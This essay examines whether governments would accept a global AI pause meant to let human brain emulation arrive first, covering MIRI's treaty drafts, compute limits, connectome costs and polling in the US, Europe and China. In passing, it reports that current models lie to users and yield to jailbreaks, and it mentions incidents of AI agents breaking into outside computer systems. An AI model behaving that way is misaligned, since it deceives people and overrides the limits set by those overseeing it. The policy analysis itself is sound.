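# Would the world's major powers accept an AI pause, and mind uploading as its purpose?

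## What would a pause for emulation ask of governments, and which governments would it need?

An AI pause is a temporary halt to developing AI systems above some level of capability or computing power. Most supporters want it to begin before anyone builds superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. A company or country can pause on its own. A global moratorium is a pause that states agree to and that binds everyone who could build such systems.

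Whole brain emulation, a line of research separate from AI development, means running a computer model of a particular brain, detailed enough to reproduce how that brain behaves. In surveys and fiction, emulating a human brain is usually called mind uploading, the copying or transfer of a person's mind to a computer. Nobody has emulated a person's brain, or even a mouse's. Some people who want to halt frontier AI (the most capable systems of the day) would use the time to develop human brain emulation, so that the first minds beyond today's human abilities are copies of people. A pause for emulation is an AI pause whose stated purpose is for human brain emulation to arrive before superintelligent AI.

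### The case for it

The clearest statement of the idea is in two footnotes to the 2024 strategy update of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian nonprofit that has worked on the dangers of advanced AI for two decades. MIRI wants governments to stop progress toward smarter-than-human AI, but it recognised that regulators might struggle to tell when it was safe to resume. Nate Soares, MIRI's president, suggested that researchers pursue whole brain emulation or human cognitive enhancement instead of building general AI from scratch, because the risks are lower and success is easier to recognise. Soares and MIRI's co-founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, also think that people at their present level of ability should not attempt alignment, the problem of making an AI pursue the goals its makers intend. They would leave that work to smarter people, and uploading is one way to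 produce such people.

Set out in steps, the argument runs like this:

1. Nobody can yet make superintelligent AI safe. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, rest this on how developers make the models. Automated training sets hundreds of billions of numerical weights, and no engineer can adjust those weights by hand to give the model a particular goal. Today's models still lie to users and still give way to prompts crafted to get round their rules, which ought to be far easier problems to fix.
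2. A halt buys time. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, argued in Axios' *First look* (2026) that delay gives society longer to prepare and to solve the problems superintelligence brings.
3. Emulated humans would bring human values with them. Yudkowsky and Soares call humans "pre-aligned" in *Why would making humans smarter help?*, a page on the website of their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, because even the cleverest people share the basic social motives of everyone else. *Biological superintelligence*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, extends the thought to brain simulations, which would avoid the alignment problem altogether provided they came first.
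4. So the halt should last until emulated humans exist. They could then work out how to build a safe superintelligence, or find a way to do without one.

The case for emulation depends mostly on human values surviving the move to a computer, and the support for that is weaker than it looks. Yudkowsky and Soares argue for biologically enhanced researchers, one or two steps beyond Einstein, who would still have ordinary human brain architecture and emotions. They want the enhancement to go slowly, and even then they think it reasonable to worry about a power grab. An emulation is a harder case because its operator could copy it, edit it or run it far faster than a living brain, and even a decent person with that much power and subjective time might make a ruinous mistake. Supporters answer that one could upload many people, enhance them gradually and stop any of them from becoming far more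 capable than the others. They add that a copied human would be less alien than a trained network. That seems a fair answer for emulations that stay close to their originals, but it is weaker for the edited, accelerated minds that would be most useful for solving alignment.

Emulation research might also speed up dangerous AI. *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful*, another Effective Altruism Forum essay, accepts that a complete human emulation would be a great help. But it argues that solving between 5% and 95% of the problems on the way would be bad, because partial knowledge of the brain is easier to turn into better AI than into a human emulation. A moratorium that held would weaken this objection but not remove it. Scher and colleagues already list new approaches to AI that need less computing power among the things that could break their agreement, and brain research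 could plausibly produce one.

### How far away emulation is

In March 2026 Eon Systems, a San Francisco company, connected a software copy of a fruit fly's brain to a simulated body, which walked, groomed itself and searched for food. According to Nexithon Technologies' *The Fly in the Machine* (2026), the model has 139,255 neurons and scored 91% for accuracy on a handful of behaviours. It cannot learn, because its connections never change. Nobody had scanned the fly's body, so the team had to infer which brain signals should drive which movements. In September a team from Google Research, the Janelia research campus and Cambridge published a fuller connectome, or wiring map, of a male fly's brain and nerve cord, with 166,700 neurons. The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) counts about 70 million neurons in a mouse and 86 billion in a human,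 roughly 600,000 times as many as in the fly. *How far are we from a human brain simulation*, from the Allen Institute, a research centre in Seattle, says a simulation also needs recordings of the brain's activity and a digital model that combines them with the wiring map. According to *The State of Brain Emulation Report 2025 launched*, recording is falling further behind mapping. It recommends studying animals with fewer than a million neurons to find out how much detail an emulation needs.

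Cost gives a rough sense of how far off human brain emulation is. Mapping a neuron cost about $16,000 in 1986, and *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* projects that the price will fall toward $1 by 2030. At $1 a neuron, mapping a human connectome would still cost about $86 billion. *Building Brains on a Computer*, by Schons, cites a 2023 estimate by Wellcome, a British research charity, that a mouse connectome would cost $200–300 million for imaging and $7–21 billion for people to check the traced connections. Wellcome's *Scaling connectomics* treats a whole mouse connectome as a goal for the next 10 to 15 years, which points to the middle or late 2030s. Better AI tools for checking could bring that forward, perhaps by a lot. But a mouse connectome would only be a wiring diagram, and the human brain has some 1,200 times as many neurons as the mouse's.

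Nobody can reliably predict when human brain emulation might be possible, but any government asked to wait for it should assume the pause would last decades. Some enthusiasts agree that the wait would be long. *Scanless Whole Brain Emulation* proposes simulating a brain's growth from the embryo instead of scanning an adult brain, and concedes that superintelligence would probably arrive first unless a long pause delayed it.

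### What the treaty drafts ask for

MIRI has published draft treaties that show what a halt of that length would involve. Scher and colleagues wrote the fullest one in November 2025, and MIRI's *Summary* (2026) goes through its fifteen articles. An earlier version, *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, is on the website for Yudkowsky and Soares's book. The drafts differ on who would govern the halt but share most of the same mechanisms.

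States would ban any training run above 10²⁴ floating-point operations, the single arithmetic steps a computer performs, and would monitor runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. Existing models could stay in use but could receive no more than 10²³ operations of further training. By 2025, about 30 models had already passed 10²⁵ operations, ten times the proposed limit for a training run.

A limit on training is hard to enforce unless inspectors know where the chips are. The drafts therefore require states to move every cluster more powerful than 16 of NVIDIA's H100 chips, about $500,000 of hardware in 2025, into declared and monitored facilities. This threshold supports the limit on training because anyone training illegally on hardware too small to declare would be very slow. Sixteen H100s at full speed need about a week to perform 10²² operations and about two years to perform 10²⁴.

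The drafts also restrict research, which Scher and colleagues dislike but think unavoidable. On the trend they cite, the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls by two-thirds each year, so the permitted cluster would have to shrink at the same rate to give the same protection. After four years the limit would be about a fifth of one H100, within the range of a home computer. Restricting research instead would mean policing a few thousand or tens of thousands of specialists. Governments would also have to accept short-notice inspections, sanctions against violators and, as a last resort, cyber or military strikes on facilities building superintelligence. A state could leave on twelve months' notice.

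None of these measures is meant for emulation. The main text of the 2025 agreement puts alignment research first among the uses of the time gained. Its possible conditions for lifting the halt include an alignment field with years of demonstrated success, agreement among experts that the methods work, and strong controls on misuse. MIRI's 2026 summary likewise refers to research into the safe design of superhuman minds. Yudkowsky and Soares do recommend human enhancement as the most promising of several uses of a shutdown, but the reading list on their page for would-be collaborators, *Enhancing Human Minds for the Alignment Problem*, covers genetic engineering and brain–computer interfaces. MIRI included emulation in its 2024 footnotes but has since dropped it from its diplomatic proposals.

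The omission may be partly tactical. *AI 2040*, a July 2026 scenario from the AI Futures Project, describes the United States and China delaying superintelligence until 2040. A reader asked why its variant with a longer halt left out human enhancement. One of the scenario's writers replied that enhancement mattered less than others supposed, that enhanced people might simply race faster, and that the topic would "raise a lot of hackles". The reader's own suggestion was to upload some wise people and run them at high speed.

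Emulation would give a moratorium a definite end, which critics say MIRI's agreement lacks. A commenter on *New report*, the announcement of the agreement, responds to this criticism that the agreement at least creates a body able to change the rules. "Until a human emulation works" is a clearer stopping point than "until experts are satisfied", but somebody would still have to certify that the emulation works. Zanichelli and colleagues define a "whole brain" as at least 95% of the neurons across 95% of the volume, but meeting that threshold wouldn't show that the emulation thinks like the person.

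A treaty pausing AI could also restrict emulation. The annotated draft defines AI as a computational system that performs tasks requiring cognition, planning or learning, which, read literally, covers an emulated human. Fitting a brain model to recorded activity could also count as a training run, because the definition includes any process that optimises an AI's parameters. An emulation project of any size would then need an exemption, which would require two thirds of a fifteen-member council under the annotated draft and could be vetoed by either the United States or China under the 2025 agreement. A pause for emulation would therefore have to include the exemption from the start, and governments would be agreeing to protect, and probably fund, one kind of digital mind while outlawing another.

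### Which governments it needs

A global moratorium would need the governments of states that have frontier AI developers, make AI chips or host large amounts of computing power, because it would fail if they refused to join.

A pause would first need the governments of the United States and China, where most AI developers are. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If both countries paused but nobody enforced the halt elsewhere, the next developer would probably catch up in a couple of years. Emulation needs decades, so an agreement between the two governments is necessary but far from sufficient.

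A pause would also need the governments of countries that supply or host AI chips. NVIDIA, an American company, designs most AI chips. TSMC makes them in Taiwan, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML builds. The chips also need high-bandwidth memory, most of which comes from South Korea, while Japanese firms supply much of the other equipment and many of the specialised materials. These suppliers could restrict future chips but have almost no control over those already installed, which depend on the government of the country where the data centre is located. A pause would therefore also need the Gulf monarchies, which are building very large data centres, and potentially any other country with cheap power and a government willing to host them.

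The judgements in the right-hand column are inferences from the structure of the industry. MIRI's drafts do not rank these countries by the harm each could do.

| Government | Main lever | Likely effect of a refusal |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Leading developers, NVIDIA, the most data centres | The moratorium fails |
| China | Closest rival developers, its own chip industry, large data centres | The moratorium fails |
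| Taiwan | TSMC's factories | Inspectors lose track of most new AI chips |
| Netherlands | ASML's machines | New chip factories can escape control |
| South Korea | High-bandwidth memory | A serious gap in supply controls |
| Japan | Chipmaking equipment and materials | A serious gap in supply controls |
| United Kingdom | Google DeepMind's headquarters, a permanent UN Security Council seat | Damaging, probably not fatal |
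| European Union | Market rules, some developers, parts for ASML's machines | Damaging, mainly through ASML |
| Gulf states | Money, energy, very large data centres | A refuge for banned training |
| India | Engineers, a growing data-centre industry | A limited refuge now, a larger one later |
| Russia | Permanent Security Council seat, capacity for secret state projects | Could block UN enforcement; little frontier computing |

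On this reading, a pause would need the United States and China. It would need the four chip suppliers almost as much, and would come to need the Gulf states as their data centres fill. If Britain, the EU as a body, India or Russia stayed out, a moratorium could be weaker or less legitimate, but it would not fail at once. Any of these four could become more important during a halt lasting decades.

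The suppliers' consent may be easier to get than their leverage suggests. American pressure has already moved the Dutch and Japanese governments to restrict exports of chipmaking equipment to China, and Scher and colleagues expect a coalition led by Washington and Beijing to attract nearly every other state. However, they want the treaty, and their forecast is untested. Taiwan would also need a separate way to take part, since Beijing is very unlikely to sign a treaty beside it. The annotated draft uses a precedent from nuclear diplomacy, in which Taiwan is outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty but declares itself bound by its principles and admits international inspectors under a three-way arrangement with the United States.

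The drafts also differ on who should hold power. The 2025 agreement starts with a council of two members, the United States and China, which must act unanimously. The annotated draft gives seats to the five permanent members of the Security Council and ten elected members, so Britain, France and Russia would have a formal say that they would not get on the basis of their chips alone.

### Three meanings of acceptance

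Public acceptance is what people in a country tell surveys they approve of or would tolerate. People sometimes misstate their views in surveys because the truth seems risky to share, which social scientists call preference falsification. Government consent is a state's willingness to sign, ratify and carry out an agreement. Public acceptance and government consent can differ. Around two thirds of Americans have told pollsters that superintelligence should wait until it is provably safe, yet Leicht and Singer (2026), in *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?*, report that President Trump had shown no interest in slowing AI and that Beijing had rejected the idea.

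Governments may decide whether to pause based on factors that polls don't measure. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states that each choose to race toward superintelligence or to pause, and assigns racing a 15% risk of catastrophe. If both governments think the harm from a catastrophe would far exceed the value of winning, both pause. If they think it would be less than the harm of losing to the rival, both race. Between these extremes, there are conditions under which both would prefer a joint pause but each fears the other will cheat, and others under which the leader pauses while the laggard races to overtake it. Whether a government agrees to pause in this model depends on how it rates the danger, how far ahead or behind it thinks it is, and how much it stands to lose by coming second. Roussel and colleagues add that self-interest may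 still not be enough if nobody can verify compliance.

In their model, pausing is simply the safe option, and no variable represents whether a government would accept a particular purpose for the pause. But suppose one of the two states expected the other to produce the first working emulations, and to copy and accelerate them. Winning the race to emulation would then bring the kind of advantage the pause was meant to remove, and a government willing to stop AI might refuse to stop it for this purpose. Yudkowsky and Soares ask people who dislike human enhancement to support a shutdown anyway, and to leave until afterwards the argument over whether enhancement should be "illegal or subsidized". A treaty with emulation as its stated purpose would have to settle that argument before anyone signed.

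## How much support is there for slowing or halting AI in different countries?

No known poll has asked the public about a treaty of that kind. Pollsters in at least seven countries have asked the simpler question of whether AI should slow down or stop, and the answers depend heavily on the wording. In September 2026, two American polls taken about a week apart found 55% and 77% support for slowing or stopping AI. That 22-point gap is nearly four times the gap between the most and least cautious of six Western countries where people answered the same question.

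### Six Western countries

The polling firm Public First surveyed more than 2,000 people in each of the United States, Canada, Britain, France, Germany and Spain for POLITICO on 13–15 September 2026. Respondents were asked whether AI has already come far enough and developers should hold back to reduce the risks, or whether developers should go on to more powerful models because of the benefits to humanity. Depending on the country, 45.1% to 50.8% took the cautious view and 30.6% to 39.8% wanted more powerful models, according to *Розвиток ШІ хочуть пригальмувати* (Молотов, 2026), a Ukrainian news report on the poll.

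News reports describe the cautious option differently. Молотов calls it a pause, while Vesti.az, an Azerbaijani outlet, calls it slowing down. Americans are much more willing to slow AI than to stop it, so it is safer to read the result as support for slowing.

The cautious view led in all six countries, since its lowest share was above the highest share for more powerful models. It is doubtful whether it had a majority in any of them, because its highest share was less than a point above half and the margin of error is 2.2 points. At least 9% of people in each country chose neither view.

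In every country, more people saw at least a moderate risk of AI destroying humanity than chose the cautious option. Between 55% and 65% of respondents called the risk moderate, substantial or almost inevitable. Those who saw this risk but did not choose the cautious option may have thought the benefits were worth it, or doubted that holding back would help. Rivalry between countries probably explains some of the gap too. Among Americans who voted for Donald Trump, 44% wanted to slow AI down and 40% thought the United States should keep up with other countries even if that meant more risk.

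YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* reports growing concern after a week of public warnings in September 2026. Greenberg's *70% of UK Public Concerned About the Economic Impact of AI* describes another British survey, in which seven in ten people worried about AI's economic effects and one in five expected civil unrest. Elena Simperl, who directs the AI institute at King's College London, thought this survey showed that the public wanted AI done "better" and was not asking for it to slow down. The findings she drew on were mostly about the economy, and her reading looks too strong given that at least 45% of Britons in the POLITICO poll chose to hold AI back.

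### "Too fast", "slow down" and "stop" in the United States

Pollsters have questioned Americans about the pace of AI more often than anyone else. Hendrix (2026), in *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast*, sets out the wording and results of five national polls from 2026, all by news organisations or universities. Three of them asked people to judge AI's speed without proposing to do anything about it:

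- On 2–5 October, *The Economist* and the polling company YouGov asked 1,381 registered voters: "Do you think artificial intelligence (AI) is advancing too quickly or too slowly?" 71% answered too quickly, 21% about the right pace and 1% too slowly.
- On 24–28 September, AP-NORC, a partnership between the Associated Press and a research institute at the University of Chicago, asked 2,140 adults whether AI technology in the United States was developing too fast, not fast enough or at about the right pace. 64% answered too fast, 27% about right and 8% not fast enough.
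- On 23–26 January, Fox News asked 1,005 registered voters whether the *use* of AI in the United States was moving too quickly, too slowly or at about the right pace. 59% answered too quickly and 33% about right.

AP-NORC's result is probably the most dependable of the three for the country as a whole. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) explains that the result comes from a panel NORC recruits by random sampling, and that it covers all adults, not just registered voters.

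Other polls give a wider range. *The public wants a say in AI development* (Gold, 2026) reported in mid-September that half of voters thought AI was moving too fast. In the spring, Digital Today's *Sanders says 97 percent of Americans want AI regulation* cited one survey that put the share of Americans with this view at 70% and another, by POLITICO, that put it at only 44%. These differences are too large to be explained by sampling error, and they make it risky to infer a trend from the Fox News figure in January to the higher ones in the autumn. Still, opinion may well have moved in between because of a run of incidents in which AI agents broke into outside computer systems, and a call from Anthropic's chief executive to moderate the pace.

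People who think AI is moving too fast don't necessarily want companies to slow down or stop. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* reports a CBS News/YouGov poll of 2,051 adults, conducted on 16–18 September, that asked what American AI companies should do about the speed of research and development. Of those polled, 12% wanted companies to stop, 43% to slow down, 37% to keep the current pace and 7% to speed up. The difference between the two questions matters most among Republicans. Between 54% and 59% of them thought AI was moving too fast in the three polls on speed, but only 41% told CBS that companies should slow down or stop. Among Democrats, 64% to 82% thought AI was moving too fast, and 68% wanted companies to slow down or stop.

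Quinnipiac University interviewed 1,202 adults the following week, on 24–27 September, and got a much more cautious result. It found that 30% wanted American companies to stop developing powerful AI systems, 47% wanted them to slow down, 14% preferred the current pace and 5% a faster one. The two polls offered nearly the same four choices, but Quinnipiac asked about "powerful" systems and specified that companies would stop or slow down "until their safety can be evaluated". The share who wanted to stop was two and a half times as large as in the earlier poll, and the share who preferred the current pace was less than half as large. The wording is the most likely cause of most of the difference, because the condition gives people a reason to stop and a point at which the stop would end. The pollsters also used different samples, which may explain some of it.

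Majorities are even larger when polls ask people to choose between safety and speed. *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) reports a Fox News poll from December 2025 in which eight in ten voters favoured developing AI carefully to manage the risks, and two in ten favoured developing it rapidly to stay ahead of countries like China. Demand Progress, an advocacy group, cites a similar Gallup result, in which 80% wanted the government to put AI safety first even if development slowed. Gallup also found that 97% of Americans agreed AI safety should be subject to rules. That figure is little help in predicting support for a halt, because people who want to stop AI and people who want only modest testing requirements can both agree that there should be rules.

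### Support for a halt ranges from 12% to 68%

American support for halting AI varies even more from poll to poll than support for slowing it down, mostly because the polls offer different answer options.

| Poll | Halt on offer | Alternatives | Support for the halt |
|---|---|---|---|
| CBS News and YouGov, September 2026 | US companies stop AI research and development | Slow down, keep the current pace, speed up | 12% |
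| AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | No systems more powerful than today's until research proves them safe | Mandatory safety and security standards | 21% |
| Quinnipiac University, September 2026 | US companies stop developing powerful systems until their safety can be evaluated | Slow down, keep the current pace, move faster | 30% |
| AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | No systems more powerful than today's until research proves them safe | No regulation | 63% |
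| Future of Life Institute, autumn 2025 | Immediate pause on advanced AI until it is proven safe | None that ruled out a pause | 64% |
| Data for Progress, September 2026 | Temporary pause on advanced AI and a permanent ban on superintelligence | Oppose the proposal | 68% |

The highest figure comes from Data for Progress, a progressive polling firm, which asked more than 1,300 likely voters about a bill by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar. Common Dreams, a progressive news site, reports that 68% supported it and 25% opposed it, with support from 72% of Democrats, 70% of independents and 63% of Republicans. In the same month, 41% of Republicans wanted companies to slow down or stop, while 63% backed this bill, which would make them stop. Much of the difference is probably because the question about the bill was yes-or-no, so Republicans who would have chosen mild regulation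 didn't have that option.

The bill's pause would also be easier to end than a pause for emulation. Under Sanders and Casar's *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, advanced development could resume once a new federal regulator was running and had set clear rules, which a government could achieve within a few years. The bill's permanent ban is broader than the word "superintelligence" suggests, because it starts with systems that *match* human performance across a broad range of tasks, as a working emulation of a person would. Voters who supported the bill were presumably not thinking about emulation.

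The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) provides the clearest evidence about alternatives. The institute, which does research and polling on AI policy, surveyed 1,007 likely voters on 10–11 June through online panels that people join by choice, and asked them to choose between pairs of policies. Respondents preferred mandatory safety and security standards to no regulation by 78% to 8%, and to a ban by 66% to 21%. They preferred a ban to no regulation by 63% to 17%.

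The "ban" would have lasted only until research proved more powerful systems safe, so it was effectively a pause. Support for this pause rose by 42 points when the institute changed the alternative policy. The institute concludes that people who chose the ban over no regulation mostly objected to leaving AI unregulated. Answers to its questions about data centres support that conclusion. 57% would ban a local data centre if the alternative was to allow it with no AI-specific rules, but 38% would ban it if its AI systems had to meet safety standards.

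The wording of the question makes the 66–21 result hard to use against a moratorium, however. The pollsters told respondents that the standards would make companies build guardrails to stop people from using AI to make bioweapons and to stop AI from evading human control. Anyone who believed the guardrails would work had little reason to prefer a ban. MIRI denies that companies can build guardrails strong enough for superintelligence, but the question was worded as if they could. In the same survey, 82% agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they could demonstrate control over it. If MIRI is right that they can't, those voters have agreed to a halt. The 82% needs discounting too, since people tend to agree with statements that pollsters read to them, and this one was presented without any drawbacks or competing policy.

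If a government were deciding whether to sign a moratorium, public support would probably start closer to 21% than to 63%, because opponents would offer regulation as the alternative, and most American voters seem to prefer regulation when it is an option. Support could grow quickly if voters lost faith in safety standards, for instance after an accident the standards should have prevented.

*The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025), a Future of Life Institute poll of 2,000 American adults, suggests that many people don't see a sharp difference between a strict slowdown and a pause. The institute organised the 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause, so it has its own position on the issue. It ran the poll from 29 September to 5 October 2025 and first gave participants short definitions of the main terms. In the poll, 73% supported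 slow, heavily regulated development and 64% supported an immediate pause until AI is proven safe. If everyone answered both questions, at least 37% supported both, although a pause would temporarily stop development of advanced AI. These people may have wanted regulated development after the pause, or they may have agreed with anything that sounded careful.

On a more specific question, 64% of respondents said superhuman AI should either wait for scientific agreement that it is safe and controllable or never be developed. For "expert-level" AI, 40% wanted a halt until it was proven safe and 17% wanted it never built, a total of 57%. Only 5% wanted either kind developed as quickly as possible. But the questions described the dangers of superhuman AI as something science might settle, so respondents could support waiting in the belief that the wait would be short. About half expected superhuman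 AI within five years.

### What American polls leave out

CBS and Quinnipiac asked Americans about stopping or slowing AI at companies in the United States, and support for a global moratorium could be higher or lower. Someone who fears that China would overtake the United States if it paused alone might reject a slowdown in those polls but accept one that bound both countries. The closely divided Trump voters in the POLITICO survey may include many such people. But a joint halt would require Americans to trust China to comply, and a respondent willing to restrain OpenAI might object to foreign inspectors.

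Neither possibility has been well tested. In an AI Policy Institute survey, 55% supported and 26% opposed coordinating with allies on AI standards, which would not have involved China. This was one of the less popular forms of oversight in the survey. In the fuller report from the Future of Life Institute (2025), international scientific organisations were among the bodies people most wanted to decide how advanced AI develops, ahead of the companies building it. But wanting scientists to have a say is very different from accepting the arrangement in MIRI's drafts, under which governments could sanction or even bomb a country that broke the rules.

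A bigger omission is how long a pause would last. The 2023 polls proposed six months. Later ones proposed a pause until safety "can be evaluated" or is "proven", with no estimate of how long that would take. Human brain emulation is likely to be decades away, and nobody knows how many of the 64% who told the Future of Life Institute they wanted an immediate pause would still want one that lasted until 2060. Support would probably fall, because many people would not live to see the benefits they hope for from AI.

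### China

Chinese evidence on a pause is thinner and older. In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute's open letter asked developers to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. Two Chinese research centres then surveyed people online about the proposal, and by 4 April, 566 people from most of China's provinces had completed the anonymous questionnaire. The Center for Long-term Artificial Intelligence's *Voices from China on "Pause Giant AI Experiments"* reports the results. Its lead author, Yi Zeng, works at the Chinese Academy of Sciences. The respondents were not typical of the country, since 92% already knew about very large AI models and 85% had used products based on them.

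Their answers to the letter's proposal were:

- 27.39% supported a pause of at least six months on training systems more powerful than GPT-4.
- 5.65% supported a six-month pause on all research into large AI models.
- 30.57% did not support a pause.
- 29.51% did not believe a pause would be effective.

The centre adds the two supporting groups to get 33.04%, slightly more than the share opposed. That sum could be too high if people could pick more than one answer, because someone who wanted to pause all research would probably have picked the narrower pause as well. Total support might then be no higher than 27.39%. But people could probably pick only one, since the percentages convert to 155, 32, 173 and 167 people, or 527 of the 566, as expected if each person gave a single answer and 39 gave some other answer or none. The centre does not publish the list of options, so 27% to 33% is the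 safest range.

This result is hard to compare with American ones because respondents could say they doubted a pause would work, an answer American pollsters did not offer. The doubters were almost as numerous as the supporters or the opponents, and they might have chosen either side if they had been forced to. Opposition would have reached 60% of the sample if all of them had opposed a pause, and support would have reached 63% if all of them had supported one.

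In written comments, several respondents said a true stop was impossible, and one called the appeal "just a show" and said six months would change nothing. Others thought AI's benefits outweighed its drawbacks, or wanted development and governance to proceed together. A few thought large models were overrated and the fears about them pointless. Supporters commonly worried that nobody understood or could control the models, that people would misuse them or lose their jobs, and that regulation was too far behind. An enforceable treaty would answer the complaint that a voluntary pause is just a gesture, but not the objections that stopping is impossible in principle or undesirable.

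Researchers working on large models were more opposed to a pause than most. The centre reports that 45.71% of them opposed one, but it also gives 45.71% as their share of all opponents. The first reading must be right, because 45.71% and the group's 81.43% support for mandatory safety rules correspond exactly to 32 and 57 people out of 70. More than 24% of AI researchers still supported a pause on AI more powerful than GPT-4, which the centre considers not much lower than in other fields.

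Regulation was far more popular than a pause. Among the Chinese respondents, 90.81% supported a mandatory framework for ethics, safety and governance covering every large AI model used in social services, including 82.66% of those who opposed the pause. This resembles the American preference for standards over a ban, and it is the most useful point of agreement between the two countries' surveys. But the Chinese survey asked about regulation and a pause separately, so respondents never had to choose between them.

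A year later, Nick Corvino and Boshen Li surveyed students at China's two most prestigious universities, Tsinghua University and Peking University (*How Do Elite Chinese Students Feel About the Risks of AI?*, 2024). On 18–20 April 2024, they recruited 510 students from Tsinghua and 518 from Peking University through "Treehole", online forums that only current students can enter. They paid each participant between 3 and 20 yuan (about $0.42 to $2.80). About 60% of participants were men, which Corvino and Li think is close to the balance at the two universities.

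Of the students, 35.16% favoured a worldwide halt of six months or more to work on large-scale AI, 43.29% opposed it and 21% were neutral or uncertain. Support for regulation was again much higher: 85.3% agreed that the Chinese government should regulate AI. Most of the students (60.7%) also disagreed that AI would be developed safely without cooperation between China and the United States, while 25.68% agreed. This suggests that some of those who opposed a halt would be open to a less drastic joint agreement.

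Corvino and Li warn against extending these results to the Chinese public. The students' views are still worth knowing because many of them may later have influence in government, companies or research. They had to give a WeChat account to be paid, which could have made some of them careful about what they said, although the question about a pause was less political than the ones about regulation and cooperation.

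### The American and Chinese answers from 2023 and 2024

American pollsters asked about the same open letter in 2023. Corvino and Li compare their own results with two of these polls. YouGov found 58% to 61% support for a pause, depending on the wording, and Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, found 51%. Rethink Priorities had changed the description of the letter's signatories from more than 1,000 technology leaders to "some" technology leaders. Support may have been higher in the YouGov poll partly because the number of experts who had signed impressed people.

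| Respondents | Support a six-month pause | Oppose it | Other answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| US adults, YouGov, 2023 | 58–61% | 19–23% | Remainder undecided or no answer |
| US adults, Rethink Priorities, 2023 | 51% | 25% | Remainder undecided or no answer |
| 566 people in China, online, April 2023 | 27–33% | 31% | 30% thought a pause would not be effective |
| 1,028 students at two Beijing universities, April 2024 | 35% | 43% | 21% neutral or uncertain |

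American support was at least 16 points higher than the students'. Some of that difference is probably due to age rather than nationality. In the AI Policy Institute's survey, 41% of American voters under 35 were more concerned than excited about AI, compared with 56% of all voters and 73% of those aged 65 or over. Younger voters were also 15 points less likely than voters overall to want compulsory government review of the most capable models. Young Americans at leading universities would have been a fairer comparison with Tsinghua and Peking students, and the gap might have been noticeably smaller. It probably would not have disappeared, since people in China are more optimistic about AI than Americans in most surveys.

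These answers are now mainly of historical interest. Developers passed GPT-4 long ago, so pausing at the letter's threshold is no longer possible, and both Chinese surveys predate the AI incidents and warnings of 2026. Chinese opinion may have grown more cautious since then, as American opinion seems to have, or people may have become less willing to stop AI development because they find AI useful.

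### Countries without a figure for a pause

No published poll appears to ask people in India, Japan, South Korea or Brazil whether they would pause AI, but large international surveys do measure how they feel about the technology. GZERO Media (2026) reports on a Public First survey of more than 18,000 people in 15 countries, including India, Japan and Brazil. Just over a third ranked AI development among their top concerns for the next five years, and it ranked above immigration, energy security and rivalry between states. Pew Research Center surveyed 28,333 adults in 24 countries outside the United States in early 2025, including India, Japan, South Korea, Brazil and the Netherlands.

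People who worry about AI do not necessarily want to pause it. In all six countries in the POLITICO poll, more people saw at least a moderate risk of extinction than wanted to hold AI back. In the United States, support for a halt varied by more than 40 points depending on the alternatives offered. An Indian or Japanese respondent who ranks AI among the world's main problems might want safety rules, job protection or a stronger domestic industry rather than a pause.

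Neither of these international surveys covered China, Russia, Taiwan or the Gulf monarchies. It is unclear whether any pollster has asked about a pause in Russia or the Gulf. Public acceptance would probably matter less there, since their governments could sign a treaty without having to win a competitive election. The elected governments of Japan and South Korea, by contrast, would have to defend restrictions on chip supplies, a major export industry, to voters whose views on a pause are unknown.

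## Why are people in China more optimistic about AI, and can their answers be compared with Western ones?

People in China were less willing than Americans to pause AI in the surveys of 2023 and 2024, and they are far more positive about the technology. The best-known comparison is *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025), an online survey of 48,340 people in 47 countries by the University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG, conducted between November 2024 and January 2025. In China, 69% said AI's benefits outweighed its risks, against 35% in the United States, according to *The Chinese are optimistic about AI, no Doomers* (2026), a blog post that quotes a *New York Times* article on the survey. Only 10% of people in China thought the risks were greater, according to a summary of the Chinese results, also titled *Trust, attitudes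 and use of artificial intelligence* (University of Melbourne and KPMG, 2025).

The average across all 47 countries was 42%. China was 27 points above it and the United States 7 points below, so most of the gap between the two countries comes from China's unusual optimism.

### Which surveys include China

At least three other recent surveys include China. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) uses a survey of 30 countries that the polling company Ipsos ran in spring 2025, and Ipsos supplied China's results separately. China and Indonesia had the largest shares of people who were excited about AI, and fewer than half in either country were nervous about it. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, asked people in seven countries how governments should regulate AI. Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch (2026), in *Beyond Killer Robots*, asked people in nine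 countries about military AI.

Several large surveys, including the Pew and Public First polls, have no Chinese respondents, so they can't be used to compare Chinese and Western answers. Pew Research Center (2025) found that people in 25 countries were on balance more concerned than excited about AI in daily life. In Pew Research Center's *Trust in the EU, U.S. and China to regulate use of AI*, a median of 27% trusted China to regulate AI effectively, compared with 13% in the United States and 7% in Japan. YouGov's *English-speaking Western countries more negative about AI than Western Europeans* compares nine Western countries.

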